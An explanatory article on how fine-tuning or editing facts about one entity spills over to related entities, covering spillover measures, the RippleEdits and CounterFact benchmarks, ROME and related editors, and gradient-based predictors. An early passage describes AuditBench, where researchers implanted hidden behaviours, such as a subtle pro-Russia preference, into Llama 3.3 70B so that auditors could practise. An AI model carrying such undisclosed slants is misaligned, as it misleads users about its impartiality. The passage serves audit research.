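# How fine-tuning a language model about one entity changes its treatment of related entities

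## What it means for training about one entity to spread to others

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model a tone, a skill or a piece of news, and some use it to change how a model treats one named person, company, country, group or place (an *entity*). The effects can spread to other entities. A model that has learned to praise one company may also give more favorable answers about a competitor that was not in the examples, and a model that has learned a new fact about one politician may start getting facts about another wrong.

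A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs again, until it has written a whole answer. The answer depends on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set automatically during training. In the first and longest stage of training, software runs the model over a huge collection of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the parameters to make those words slightly more likely. Later stages turn the model into a chatbot by adjusting the parameters in a similar way, using examples of good answers or judgments about which of two answers is better.

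Fine-tuning carries on from there, with anything from a few dozen examples to tens of thousands. Developers do not set aside a separate block of parameters for each company or politician, so a nudge that makes praise for one company more likely also alters numbers that the model uses when it writes about others. The *base model*, here, is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning under discussion. (Many researchers keep that phrase for a model that has had only the first stage of training.)

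### Training a disposition

Suppose a developer wants a model to praise A, an invented company that makes running shoes. The developer generates a few thousand conversations in which a user asks about shoes, jogging, or A itself, and the assistant praises A. The developer mixes in ordinary conversations on other subjects, so that the model does not bring up running shoes when someone asks for a soup recipe, and then fine-tunes the model on all of them. If the model now praises A in conversations quite unlike the training ones, it has acquired a disposition, meaning a stable tendency in how it treats an entity. Other dispositions might include refusing to criticise A, or acting in A's interest when booking something on a user's behalf.

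Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with a country in *AuditBench*. One of the 14 behaviours they implanted in language models is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. For one version, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on 3,000 conversations meant to demonstrate the preference and 3,000 general ones meant to keep the model normal on most inputs. The scenarios behind the demonstrations included borderline cases where the preference should not show, which helps define the behaviour's limits. For another version, they replaced the conversations with 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way.

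They built these models for practising audits. In an audit, someone examines a finished model for dispositions that its designer, meaning whoever chose its training, has not disclosed. The spread matters to an auditor because a model may favour B as a by-product of training about A. In that case, the finding is poor evidence of what the designer intended for B.

### Four explanations for a warmer answer

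Suppose the training on A has worked. An observer now asks the model about B, A's rival in running shoes, and C, an unrelated maker of garden furniture. Neither appears in the fine-tuning data. The answers about B are warmer than the observer expected, and four different things could explain this.

One possibility is that the model should be warmer toward the related entity. Suppose company A owns a sock maker. If the model has learned that A's products are excellent, and the socks are A's products, then praising the socks applies the training correctly. Research on knowledge editing, the practice of changing one fact that a model states, makes a similar distinction between changes that should spread and changes that should not. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) uses *portability* to mean the extent to which an edit carries over to facts that follow from it. For example,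 after an edit to who is President of the United States, the model's answer about the president's party should change as well. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the matching requirement, *locality*, which is that unrelated knowledge should stay as it was. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a positive ripple effect as a change in a fact that should have changed with the edit, and a negative one as a change in a fact that should have stayed the same. If an edit moves an athlete to a new team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not.

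When training teaches a model facts about A, logic mostly settles whether a change in its answers about another entity is a consequence of those facts. This is harder to settle for dispositions. Reasonable people could disagree about whether liking A commits a model to liking A's founder, or the town where A has its factory, and no calculation will decide it for them. Praise for A can also imply a lower opinion of B. If the training conversations describe A's running shoe as the best on the market, a model that becomes less willing to rank B's shoe first is only being consistent. It is therefore safer to ask about B alone ("Is B a good company?") than to ask for a comparison with A. The observer should also write down which entities the training has implications for before looking at any answers, because afterwards almost any result can be made to look like a consequence.

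The explanation that matters most here is *entity spillover*, in which the model treats B differently because B is related to A. The change is larger than for unconnected companies, and nothing in the training calls for it. B is a *near entity*, meaning one that resembles or has ties to the trained entity but is absent from the fine-tuning data. C is a *control entity*, which is of the same general kind but lacks the tie. Training that praises A might make the model more favorable to B, perhaps because both are shoe companies, or less favorable because the two are rivals, even on questions that don't involve comparing them.

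A third possibility is that the cheerful training conversations have made the model warmer about everything, including B, C and every other company. This is *general drift*, change that comes from fine-tuning itself, whatever the data were about. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, make the same distinction for personality-like traits such as cooperation and power-seeking, but define the terms slightly differently. They use "spillover" for any shift from baseline in a trait they did not train, and "drift" for changes that recur whichever trait they trained. Their spillover therefore includes drift, whereas entity spillover as defined above excludes it. They also looked for drift directly by training extra copies of their models on data built in the same way but designed to bring out no particular trait. In the shoe example,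 the equivalent would be a second copy of the model fine-tuned on equally cheerful conversations that never mention A.

Finally, the fine-tuning may not have changed how the model treats B. The base model may already have favoured B, because its pretraining text was full of good reviews or because of some later stage of training that had nothing to do with shoes. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, look for such a preference by writing sentences that already contain enough evidence for the correct label, swapping only the name, and checking whether the model's label changes. For example, a country whose funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof is not credible, whichever country it is, so if the label changes with the name, the model is responding to the name. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing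 Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, test something closer to ordinary use. They ask many realistic questions on behalf of different kinds of user and compare which brands and cultures appear among the top choices. Either method can show that a model favours B over C today, but a single round of testing cannot show when the preference arose.

### Measuring the spread

To distinguish these, the observer needs the same measurement from both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The observer can put a fixed set of questions about an entity to each model and count the share of favourable answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used a version of this to check that their training had worked. They generated 50 scenarios for each behaviour, had another language model score each response on a ten-point scale, and reported the fraction scoring at least five for both the trained and untrained models.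 The wording has to stay the same in both rounds, because changing it can change what is being measured. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, treats "name a running shoe brand" and "recommend a running shoe brand" as separate questions, since the first elicits whatever comes to mind and the second elicits a judgment.

For any entity e, then, with rates in percentage points:

change(e) = rate of favourable answers after training − rate before training

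net change(e) = change(e) − average change for the control entities

spillover ratio for B = net change(B) ÷ net change(A)

The net change for B is the net spillover to B. The ratio expresses it as a fraction of what the training did to its actual target, which allows a rough comparison between a heavy-handed fine-tuning run and a light one. With invented numbers:

| Entity | Before | After | Change | Net change |
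|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the trained entity | 50% | 90% | +40 | +35 |
| B, the rival | 50% | 65% | +15 | +10 |
| Control entities (C and others), average | 50% | 55% | +5 | 0 |

The ratio is 10 divided by 35, or about 0.29, so B gained a little under three points for every ten that the training added to A beyond the general drift.

Subtracting the "before" rate removes any preference the base model already had, and subtracting the controls' average removes general drift. Economists call this difference in differences. Neither subtraction removes changes that the training implies. The sock maker that A owns could produce exactly the same 0.29 as B, and only the earlier decision about what ought to follow from the training distinguishes them.

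Without the controls, an observer would see that B rose 15 points and A rose 40, and would report a ratio of 0.375. That ratio counts five points of a general rise in positivity as an effect specific to rivals. The error would be worse if B had risen only to 55%, because the observer would report a five-point spillover when there was none, since C rose by just as much. If B had stayed at 50% while the controls rose to 55%, the observer would conclude that training on A had not affected B, although B had fallen five points relative to companies with no connection to A.

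Leaving out the "before" measurement is a harder mistake to notice, because it doesn't change the answer in the table. After training, B is at 65% and the controls are at 55%, and this ten-point gap equals the net spillover only because they all started at 50%. If B had started at 60% and the controls at 50%, both would have risen five points, so the net spillover would be zero and the whole gap would reflect a preference that existed before training. If B had started at 70%, it would have fallen five points while the controls rose five, making the net spillover minus ten. An observer with only the final rates would wrongly report that training had helped B.

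### Where the measure can mislead

The measured spillover depends on the choice of controls. The subtraction assumes that, without any special tie to A, B would have moved by about as much as the controls did. If C supplies rubber to A, some of the spillover may reach C too, and subtracting it makes the spillover to B look smaller than it is. Similarly, if the training lifts companies in general but not rivers or football clubs, using only companies as controls hides that lift, because the subtraction removes it as drift. Detecting it requires additional controls of another kind. One control is rarely enough, because a single company can move for reasons specific to it.

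Rates also cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A control that starts at 97% can gain at most three points, so its small change might be mistaken for an absence of drift. Hunter and colleagues guard against this by converting scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the rate divided by its complement, which stretches the scale near its ends. On this scale, the changes in the invented example become about 2.20 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.20 for the controls, and the ratio drops from 0.29 to 0.21. Neither ratio is the true one, but ratios from experiments that use different scales cannot be compared. A ratio also means little if the training hardly changed A, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any value. Hunter and colleagues drop runs in which the trained trait changed by less than a set minimum.

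B's change could also be due to chance. If each rate rests on 100 separate questions, with fresh ones after training, the typical chance error in B's change is about seven points, so a net spillover of ten points is weak evidence. With 1,000 questions, the error shrinks to about two points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for calculating beforehand the smallest difference a given set of questions can reliably detect. Asking the same questions in both rounds and comparing the answers question by question usually helps too, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases when it estimates the error.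 It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true change there is zero, so any change the test finds is noise, and B's ten points need to be well above that level.

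## Changing one fact about one person: the RippleEdits tests

Spread is simplest to study in knowledge editing, because each edit changes a single fact and researchers can often work out what else should change. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain). An edit usually keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, so that Messi now plays for Inter Miami. If a relation allows several objects, as with siblings, an edit can add one instead.

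*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the other triples that the model must add, change or delete to reflect the new state of the world. Messi's move might change his league and his country of residence. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change far more, including the country the Colosseum is in and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change little outside his family.

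An edit's *severity* is the number of triples it affects. Severity tends to be higher for well-known entities, because more facts depend on them and more of those facts appear in the model's training data. In Wikidata, the public database behind the benchmark, the benchmark's popular subjects have about 115 facts each on average, and its randomly chosen ones have about 13.

### Six tests

The RippleEdits benchmark tests a model on facts within two steps of the edited fact. One example edit, which gives Prince a false sibling named Nicholas Carminowe, can illustrate all six kinds of question.

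Four kinds of test check for missing spread, meaning facts that should have changed but did not. *Logical generalisation* covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule. Siblinghood is mutual, so the model should now name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe. *Compositionality I* combines the edit with a fact the model could already state about the new object, Carminowe. Asked about the professions of Prince's siblings, the model should now include Carminowe's. *Compositionality II* starts from a different subject that is linked to Prince. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the model should now name Carminowe as a sibling of the label's founder. *Subject aliasing* repeats the edited question using another name for Prince, Prince Roger Nelson.

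The other two check that the edit doesn't change facts it should leave alone. *Preservation* applies when a relation can have several objects, and checks that the model keeps the old ones. For example, Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister. *Relation specificity* checks that the subject's other relations stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is.

Both tests for unwanted spread check only facts about the edited subject. An edit could preserve the model's correct answers about Prince's mother and sister, make it wrong about the families of a dozen other musicians, and still get full marks on both tests. Cohen and colleagues left measuring that kind of damage to existing benchmarks.

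### The scores in 2023

The paper describes RippleEdits as having 5,000 edits, but the three subsets it lists add up to 4,000. The subsets contain 2,000 real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 questions on average, which a program generated from hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations.

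Cohen and colleagues tested five models with between 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and GPT-3. All are now several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of how well a current model would perform.

Cohen and colleagues compared three editing methods. MEND trains an auxiliary network to turn the ordinary fine-tuning update for a fact into a more local one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which rewrites the weights of one layer so that the subject's name brings up the new object. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that".

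The RippleEdits tests scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. This filter serves as a "before" measurement, but it discards many questions. For GPT-2 XL, it left only 29% of the questions on the recent facts.

Averaged over the three subsets, the percentages of correct answers for GPT-2 XL were:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
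| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The most striking result is in the last row. After the edit, the model got wrong about 60% or more of the facts about the subject that it had known and that the edit gave no reason to change. Models did well on subject aliasing, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. Preservation scores varied widely. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL scored 100% for popular subjects and 20% for random ones, but neither figure is very reliable because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits.

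As expected, models seemed to handle more severe edits less well. When ROME edited GPT-J, the model answered 53.8% of the logical-generalisation questions correctly for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. One possible reason is that popular subjects have more dependent facts to update. Another is that training text repeats the old facts about famous people more often, which may make those facts harder to change.

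Cohen and colleagues also examined samples of 200 failures. After ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with words like "unknown", and in the rest it produced a wrong answer or unrelated text. In most failures, then, the edit had changed the model's response about the related fact without making it correct.

Stating the fact in the prompt usually worked better than editing the model. For popular subjects, LLaMA scored 22.0% on logical generalisation after a ROME edit and 57.2% with the prompt. On relation specificity, it scored 20.6% after the edit and 78.0% with the prompt. Averaged over all tests and subsets, the prompt scored 29 points higher than ROME for LLaMA and more than 10 points higher for GPT-NeoX. LLaMA could evidently draw many of these inferences when the prompt stated the new fact, so much of the failure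 came from the editing. But even with no change to any parameter, adding one sentence to the prompt disrupted more than a fifth of the facts that should have stayed the same in the relation specificity test for popular subjects.

The prompt did not always give the best results. On recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 29.0% on compositionality I with the prompt and 54.3% with ROME. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) later added worked examples of the reasoning, which raised accuracy on RippleEdits from 82.0% to 89.8% for Vicuna-7B, a model derived from LLaMA. With GPT-J, the same technique reached 47.5%, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2%.

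### Facts about similar subjects

RippleEdits does not test whether facts about *other* entities stay the same, but the earlier CounterFact dataset, by Meng and colleagues, does. It has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert. Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The test then prompts the model for the locations of other places in Paris, such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. The model passes on the Louvre if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". Its neighbourhood score is the share of these questions it passes.

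They chose neighbours in this way because they expected subjects with similar internal encodings to suffer most, and the algebra of their own method shows why. ROME treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject's name, that layer receives a vector k, the key, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce a second vector, the value, from which later layers draw facts about the subject. To insert a fact, ROME finds a value v\* that leads to the new answer, then alters W so that the edited subject's key k\* produces v\*. It follows from their update formula that the value for any other subject, with key k′, shifts by

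(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C records how keys vary together across a sample of Wikipedia text. The first bracket is the change that the edit makes to its own subject. The rest is a single number, equal to 1 for that subject and close to 0 for a subject whose key has nothing in common with it. If the number for the Louvre were 0.2, a fifth of the Eiffel Tower's change would land on the Louvre. (In ordinary fine-tuning, a related overlap matters, between the directions in which two facts push the parameters.)

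Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods, including plain fine-tuning of one layer on the new statement and a version that capped how far each weight could move. The paraphrase column gives the share of reworded questions on which the model preferred the new answer to the old:

| Method | Paraphrases, GPT-2 XL | Neighbourhood, GPT-2 XL | Neighbourhood, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
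| Fine-tuning | 87.9 | 40.4 | 10.3 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 48.7 | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the new fact well but badly damaged the model's answers about neighbouring entities. The damage was worst in GPT-J, where the new answer became the more likely one for nine in ten neighbourhood questions. Limiting how much the weights could change protected the neighbours, but the edit then often failed when the wording changed. ROME did well on both neighbours and rewordings. In one example, after a MEND edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Robert Millikan, another physicist, also worked in medicine.

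The test has no control entities, so the fall from 78.1 to 40.4 is not clear evidence of entity spillover. Fine-tuning a model on a sentence that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome may make it more likely to end any sentence about where something is with "Rome". The model might then place Big Ben in Rome as readily as the Louvre. Only a comparison with landmarks outside Paris would show whether the Parisian ones were affected more.

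The paper's closest equivalent to a control is a second benchmark, zsRE, which draws its unrelated facts at random. Plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on those facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. Meng and colleagues conclude that damage concentrates on neighbours, and that a random sample of facts mostly misses it. This is suggestive, but zsRE uses different edits and requires an exact answer instead of a preference between two, and accuracy had little room to fall from 24%.

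*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a reason for such low starting points. Before any edit, only about a third of the sampled zsRE reference answers agreed with Llama 3 8B's own answers. Even when they agreed, the model reproduced the reference answer's exact wording about 0.5% of the time.

They also criticise the neighbourhood test as too lenient, since it detects only a switch to the edit's new answer. If the probability of "Paris" for the Louvre fell from 90% to 30% while "Rome" rose from 1% to 20%, the model would still pass. It would also pass if its top answer became "Lyon", as long as "Rome" stayed less likely than "Paris". They propose comparing the model's full probability distribution before and after the edit, which requires no reference answer. One measure they use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which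 is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ.

### Planning the neighbourhood in advance

By 2026 researchers had many more editing methods, but edits still failed to change some related facts that should have changed and altered others that should not have. Huang and colleagues applied five existing editors to GPT-J and checked facts around each edit. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. These unwanted changes were more common when the facts had keys close to the edited fact's key, which fits the algebra above, although the researchers treat this as a correlation.

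Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), decides what should happen to the surrounding facts before it changes any weights. For an edit that replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president, it uses logical rules to list facts that must change too, such as the First Lady, and facts that must not, such as the capital and the currency. It then chooses new values for the edited fact and its dependants together, by making the following sum as small as possible:

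- how improbable the new values make the correct new answers;
- 1.2 times the total size of the changes, counting a change more heavily if its key resembles that of a protected fact;
- 0.9 times the differences between the new values, counting a pair more heavily if their keys are close together.

If the chosen values still don't produce the right answers, JNO does not make the edit. Otherwise it changes the weights using an existing technique designed to limit the effect on other stored knowledge.

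The main test was 839 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. Huang and colleagues gave every competing method the same lists of surrounding facts, so JNO's advantage is not simply that it had more to work from. For Llama 3 8B, the percentages were:

| Test | ROME | Best competing method | JNO | JNO with no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | 96.3 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
| Logical generalisation | 53.8 | 63.1 | 72.1 | 66.4 |
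| Compositionality I and II | 37.3 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| Relation specificity | 36.1 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 66.5 |
| Preservation | 36.1 | 49.7 | 63.8 | 57.2 |

A method can score better at leaving other facts unchanged by refusing difficult edits. JNO refused 31 of the 839 edits (3.7%), which lowered its edit success by about three points. When it has to make every edit (last column), it still beats the best competitor on everything except edit success and subject aliasing, but by smaller margins. Refusals helped more than their number would suggest, probably because the edits accumulated in one model and a bad edit could spoil later ones.

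These scores can't be compared with the 2023 scores to measure progress, because Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, while Huang and colleagues made edits in sequence and counted every request. ROME scored 58.2% on subject aliasing, where every method scored at least 86.8% in 2023, which gives some idea of how much harder the new conditions are.

The neighbourhood test shows the same thing. ROME's score on GPT-J was 78.9% when Meng and colleagues tested one edit at a time. It was 51.8%, close to chance, in the 2026 experiments, which applied 2,000 edit requests in sequence. JNO scored 76.6% on Llama 3, slightly above the best competitor's 75.0%.

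Its lead was clearer on the stricter comparison that Liu and colleagues recommend, where its divergence on CounterFact was 0.32, against 0.43 for MEMIT, the closest competitor. The two measures can rank the safety of methods differently. AlphaEdit, another competitor, scored much higher than MEMIT on the neighbourhood test (65.6% to 47.4%) but had a larger divergence, 0.62. The divergence figures come from a smaller sample of 200 edits, which may explain part of the reversal.

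### Where the logic runs out

JNO works from a list of what should change and what should stay, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about facts missing from that list. Drawing up the list takes some judgment even when everything on it is a fact. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should survive the edit, yet they also describe a rule that siblings share a mother, which would give Prince the same mother as Nicholas Carminowe. If someone resolves this by deciding that the two are half-brothers, the questions have right answers again.

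The tests for whether an edit fails to spread depend on an answer key, and nobody can write one from Wikidata for a change in attitude. If a model has learned to praise Messi, for example, Wikidata doesn't show how warmly it should speak of Cristiano Ronaldo.

The neighbourhood test is easier to adapt, because it can show that the answers about Ronaldo changed without anyone having to decide whether they should have. Praise can be stronger or weaker, so measuring how much the answers changed would work better than checking for one particular new answer.

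## Why an update about one entity moves another: overlapping gradients

Unlike ROME, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts parameters throughout the model in many small steps. Each step follows a *gradient*, the direction to move the parameters to make a given output more likely. If the gradients for two statements point partly the same way, a step that makes one statement more likely also makes the other more likely, even if only one is in the training data.

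### A single training step

Suppose one statement praises A, the shoe company, and another praises its rival B, but only the statement about A is in the training data. Let θ be the model's parameters, as one long list of numbers, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities the model gives the two statements. Training uses log-probabilities because a statement's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. Let g_A be the gradient of log p_A and g_B the gradient of log p_B. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases.

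One step of training on the statement about A moves the parameters along g_A:

θ_new = θ + η g_A

Here η (eta) is the step size, a small positive number that the developer chooses. To find the effect on B, multiply the change in each parameter by the rate at which log p_B responds to it, and add up the results:

change in log p_B ≈ η (g_A · g_B)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. A parameter that affects only one of the statements contributes nothing. The total is positive if the parameter changes that make one statement more likely mostly make the other more likely too, and negative if they mostly make it less likely.

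The same formula gives the effect on A itself, which is η times the squared length of g_A. Dividing one by the other removes the step size:

change for B ÷ change for A ≈ (g_A · g_B) ÷ |g_A|² = cosine × |g_B| ÷ |g_A|

The bars stand for length, and the cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues derived this ratio in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) as a measure of how similarly a network treats two inputs. It is a one-step counterpart of the spillover ratio, before any subtraction for controls. The ratio depends on which entity the developer trains. If the cosine is 0.5 and g_B is twice as long as g_A, raising A's log-probability by 1 raises B's by 1, but raising B's by 1 raises A's by only 0.25.

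Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the formula to every possible answer at once. In their introductory example, training a network to label one image of a handwritten digit as a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for a similar-looking 9, but barely affects images that look quite different. The probability of the trained answer rises for similar inputs whether or not that answer is correct for them.

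### A toy model with three entities

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with two parameters, w = (w₁, w₂). Each entity has a fixed pair of numbers x, and its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which might represent how favourably the model treats it. The three entities are A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), all of length 1. The overlap is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and zero between A and C. When w = (0, 0), every score is zero.

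The target score for A is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w·A − 1)². Its gradient is (w·A − 1)A, which is −A at the start. A step of size 0.5 in the opposite direction moves w to (0.5, 0). A now scores 0.5, B scores 0.4 and C still scores 0. B's score rose 80% as much as A's because B's overlap with A is 0.8. Training until A reaches 1 would bring B to 0.8 and leave C at 0.

Suppose the developer notices the effect on B and adds examples to cancel it, so that A must score exactly 1 and B exactly 0. The requirement for A fixes w₁ at 1, so only w₂ can lower B. Solving 0.8 + 0.6w₂ = 0 gives w₂ = −4/3. C's score depends only on w₂, so it also falls to −4/3. C has moved further than A, even though it has no overlap with A and appears nowhere in the data. C would fall further if B were closer to A. With B = (0.96, 0.28), it would fall to about −3.4.

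A real model has far more parameters, so there are usually many ways to keep its treatment of B unchanged, and some of them would also leave C unchanged. But the loss doesn't favour those unless the data also cover C.

Huang and colleagues proved a related result for edits to a single layer. If an edit must leave a protected fact unchanged, and the cosine between the keys of the edited and protected facts is d, the weight change must be at least 1/√(1 − d²) times as large as the edit alone would need. In the toy model d is 0.8, so this factor is 5/3, which is exactly the length of (1, −4/3).

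Repairing neighbours has had mixed results in practice too. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and then re-edited the facts most similar to the edited one. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability. Re-editing five facts lowered overall perplexity substantially, but extending this to ten raised it slightly. They attribute the rise to complications from making so many edits, and the toy model suggests one possible complication.

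### When one step is a poor guide

The formula is exact in the toy model because the score is linear in w. A language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so the formula is only approximate, and the error in a single step grows roughly with the square of the step size. A bigger problem is that both gradients change during fine-tuning, which may take hundreds or thousands of steps. Many developers also use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, so the model does not move exactly along g_A even at the start.

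Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied when the gradients at the start of fine-tuning remain a good guide to the whole run. They add a penalty for moving the parameters away from their original values, and prove an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and a linear approximation of it. The bound still grows with training time, and the proof assumes squared-error loss. Conventional fine-tuning has no such penalty, and they cite earlier experiments in which the linear behaviour did not always appear.

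Ren and Sutherland found that some effects reverse during training. They fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 questions with preferred answers, and measured the log-probability of other answers after every 25 updates. Rewordings of the preferred answers became slightly more probable at first, then less. In their explanation, overlapping gradients raise the probability of similar answers early on, but this effect weakens as the model learns its examples. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so the trained answer's continuing rise eventually lowers the others.

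That competition is between answers to the same question, so it does not necessarily reverse the effect on a separate question about B. In another of their results, which is closer to entity spillover, the preferred answer to one training question kept gaining probability as an answer to a different question. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to praise A might reuse phrases about A when a user asks about B.

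Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Ren and Sutherland show that when this training lowers the probability of an already improbable answer, most of the lost probability moves to whichever answer was previously the most probable. So if a developer penalises criticism of A, the model may also become more likely to give the answer it already favoured.

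### GradSim

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, made an early attempt to predict ripple effects from gradients. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of two facts:

GradSim(x, y) = cosine(gradient of P(answer to x), gradient of P(answer to y))

GradSim uses probabilities instead of log-probabilities, but the cosine is the same because for any one answer the two gradients point the same way. Taking the cosine discards the gradients' lengths, so GradSim can rank facts by how closely their gradients align but can't give the size of a change.

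Qin and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, mainly using the edits about popular subjects in RippleEdits. For facts that should change along with the edited one, they measured how often the model gave the correct new answer in 50 attempts, how much that answer's log-probability rose, and that rise as a fraction of the rise for the edited fact. The highest correlation between these measures and GradSim was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. However, the results form two clusters, which they think are probably successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even when GradSim predicts little within either cluster.

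They used GradSim to explain three kinds of failure. Suppose an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", both models still answered "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar, so raising one answer raised the other. (The paper's abstract links all three failures to low GradSim, but the results for negation show the opposite.)

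The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, although the edit implies Arabic. Qin and colleagues call this an over-ripple error. For the language question, the gradient for the answer "Syria" was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

When Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, was edited in one language and questioned in the other, GradSim was mostly near zero and the new fact usually failed to carry over. Gradients evidently depend on wording as well as meaning, since those of a statement and its negation can overlap more than those of a statement and its translation. Someone who trains a model on English praise for A and tests for spillover to B only in Chinese might therefore miss it.

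GradSim was much worse at predicting unwanted spread, showing no significant correlation with how much facts changed when they should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues found a similar split in 2026. Wanted changes carried over more often when pretraining had tied two facts more closely together in the parameters, but the link between these ties and damage to protected facts was weaker. Closer keys went with more damage, but they helped wanted changes only up to a point.

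### CLaRE

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predict ripple effects without computing gradients. Their measure, CLaRE, compares the model's *representations* of two facts, which are the vectors of internal activity that encode them. They run the model on a prompt about each fact and record the activity at the end of the subject's name, in the deepest of the layers that earlier experiments tie to factual recall. The score is the cosine between the two vectors. If nobody has identified those layers for a model, a layer about a third of the way through works almost as well.

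Charpiat and colleagues show that, in a simple network, each entry in a gradient is the activity passing through a connection multiplied by how much the receiving neuron affects the network's output. A language model reuses its parameters at every word, so each entry is a sum of such products. Similar activity should still tend to produce overlapping gradients, unless the effects on the output differ.

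Baser and colleagues assembled 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs, each with a fact to edit and a fact to watch, and applied five editing methods. They measured the change in the model's whole output (before its conversion into probabilities) and the change in the log-probability of the watched fact's original answer. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor's ranking of the pairs and their ranking by actual change, as a range across the five methods.

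| Model | Change measured | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Whole output | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | Whole output | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Whole output | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

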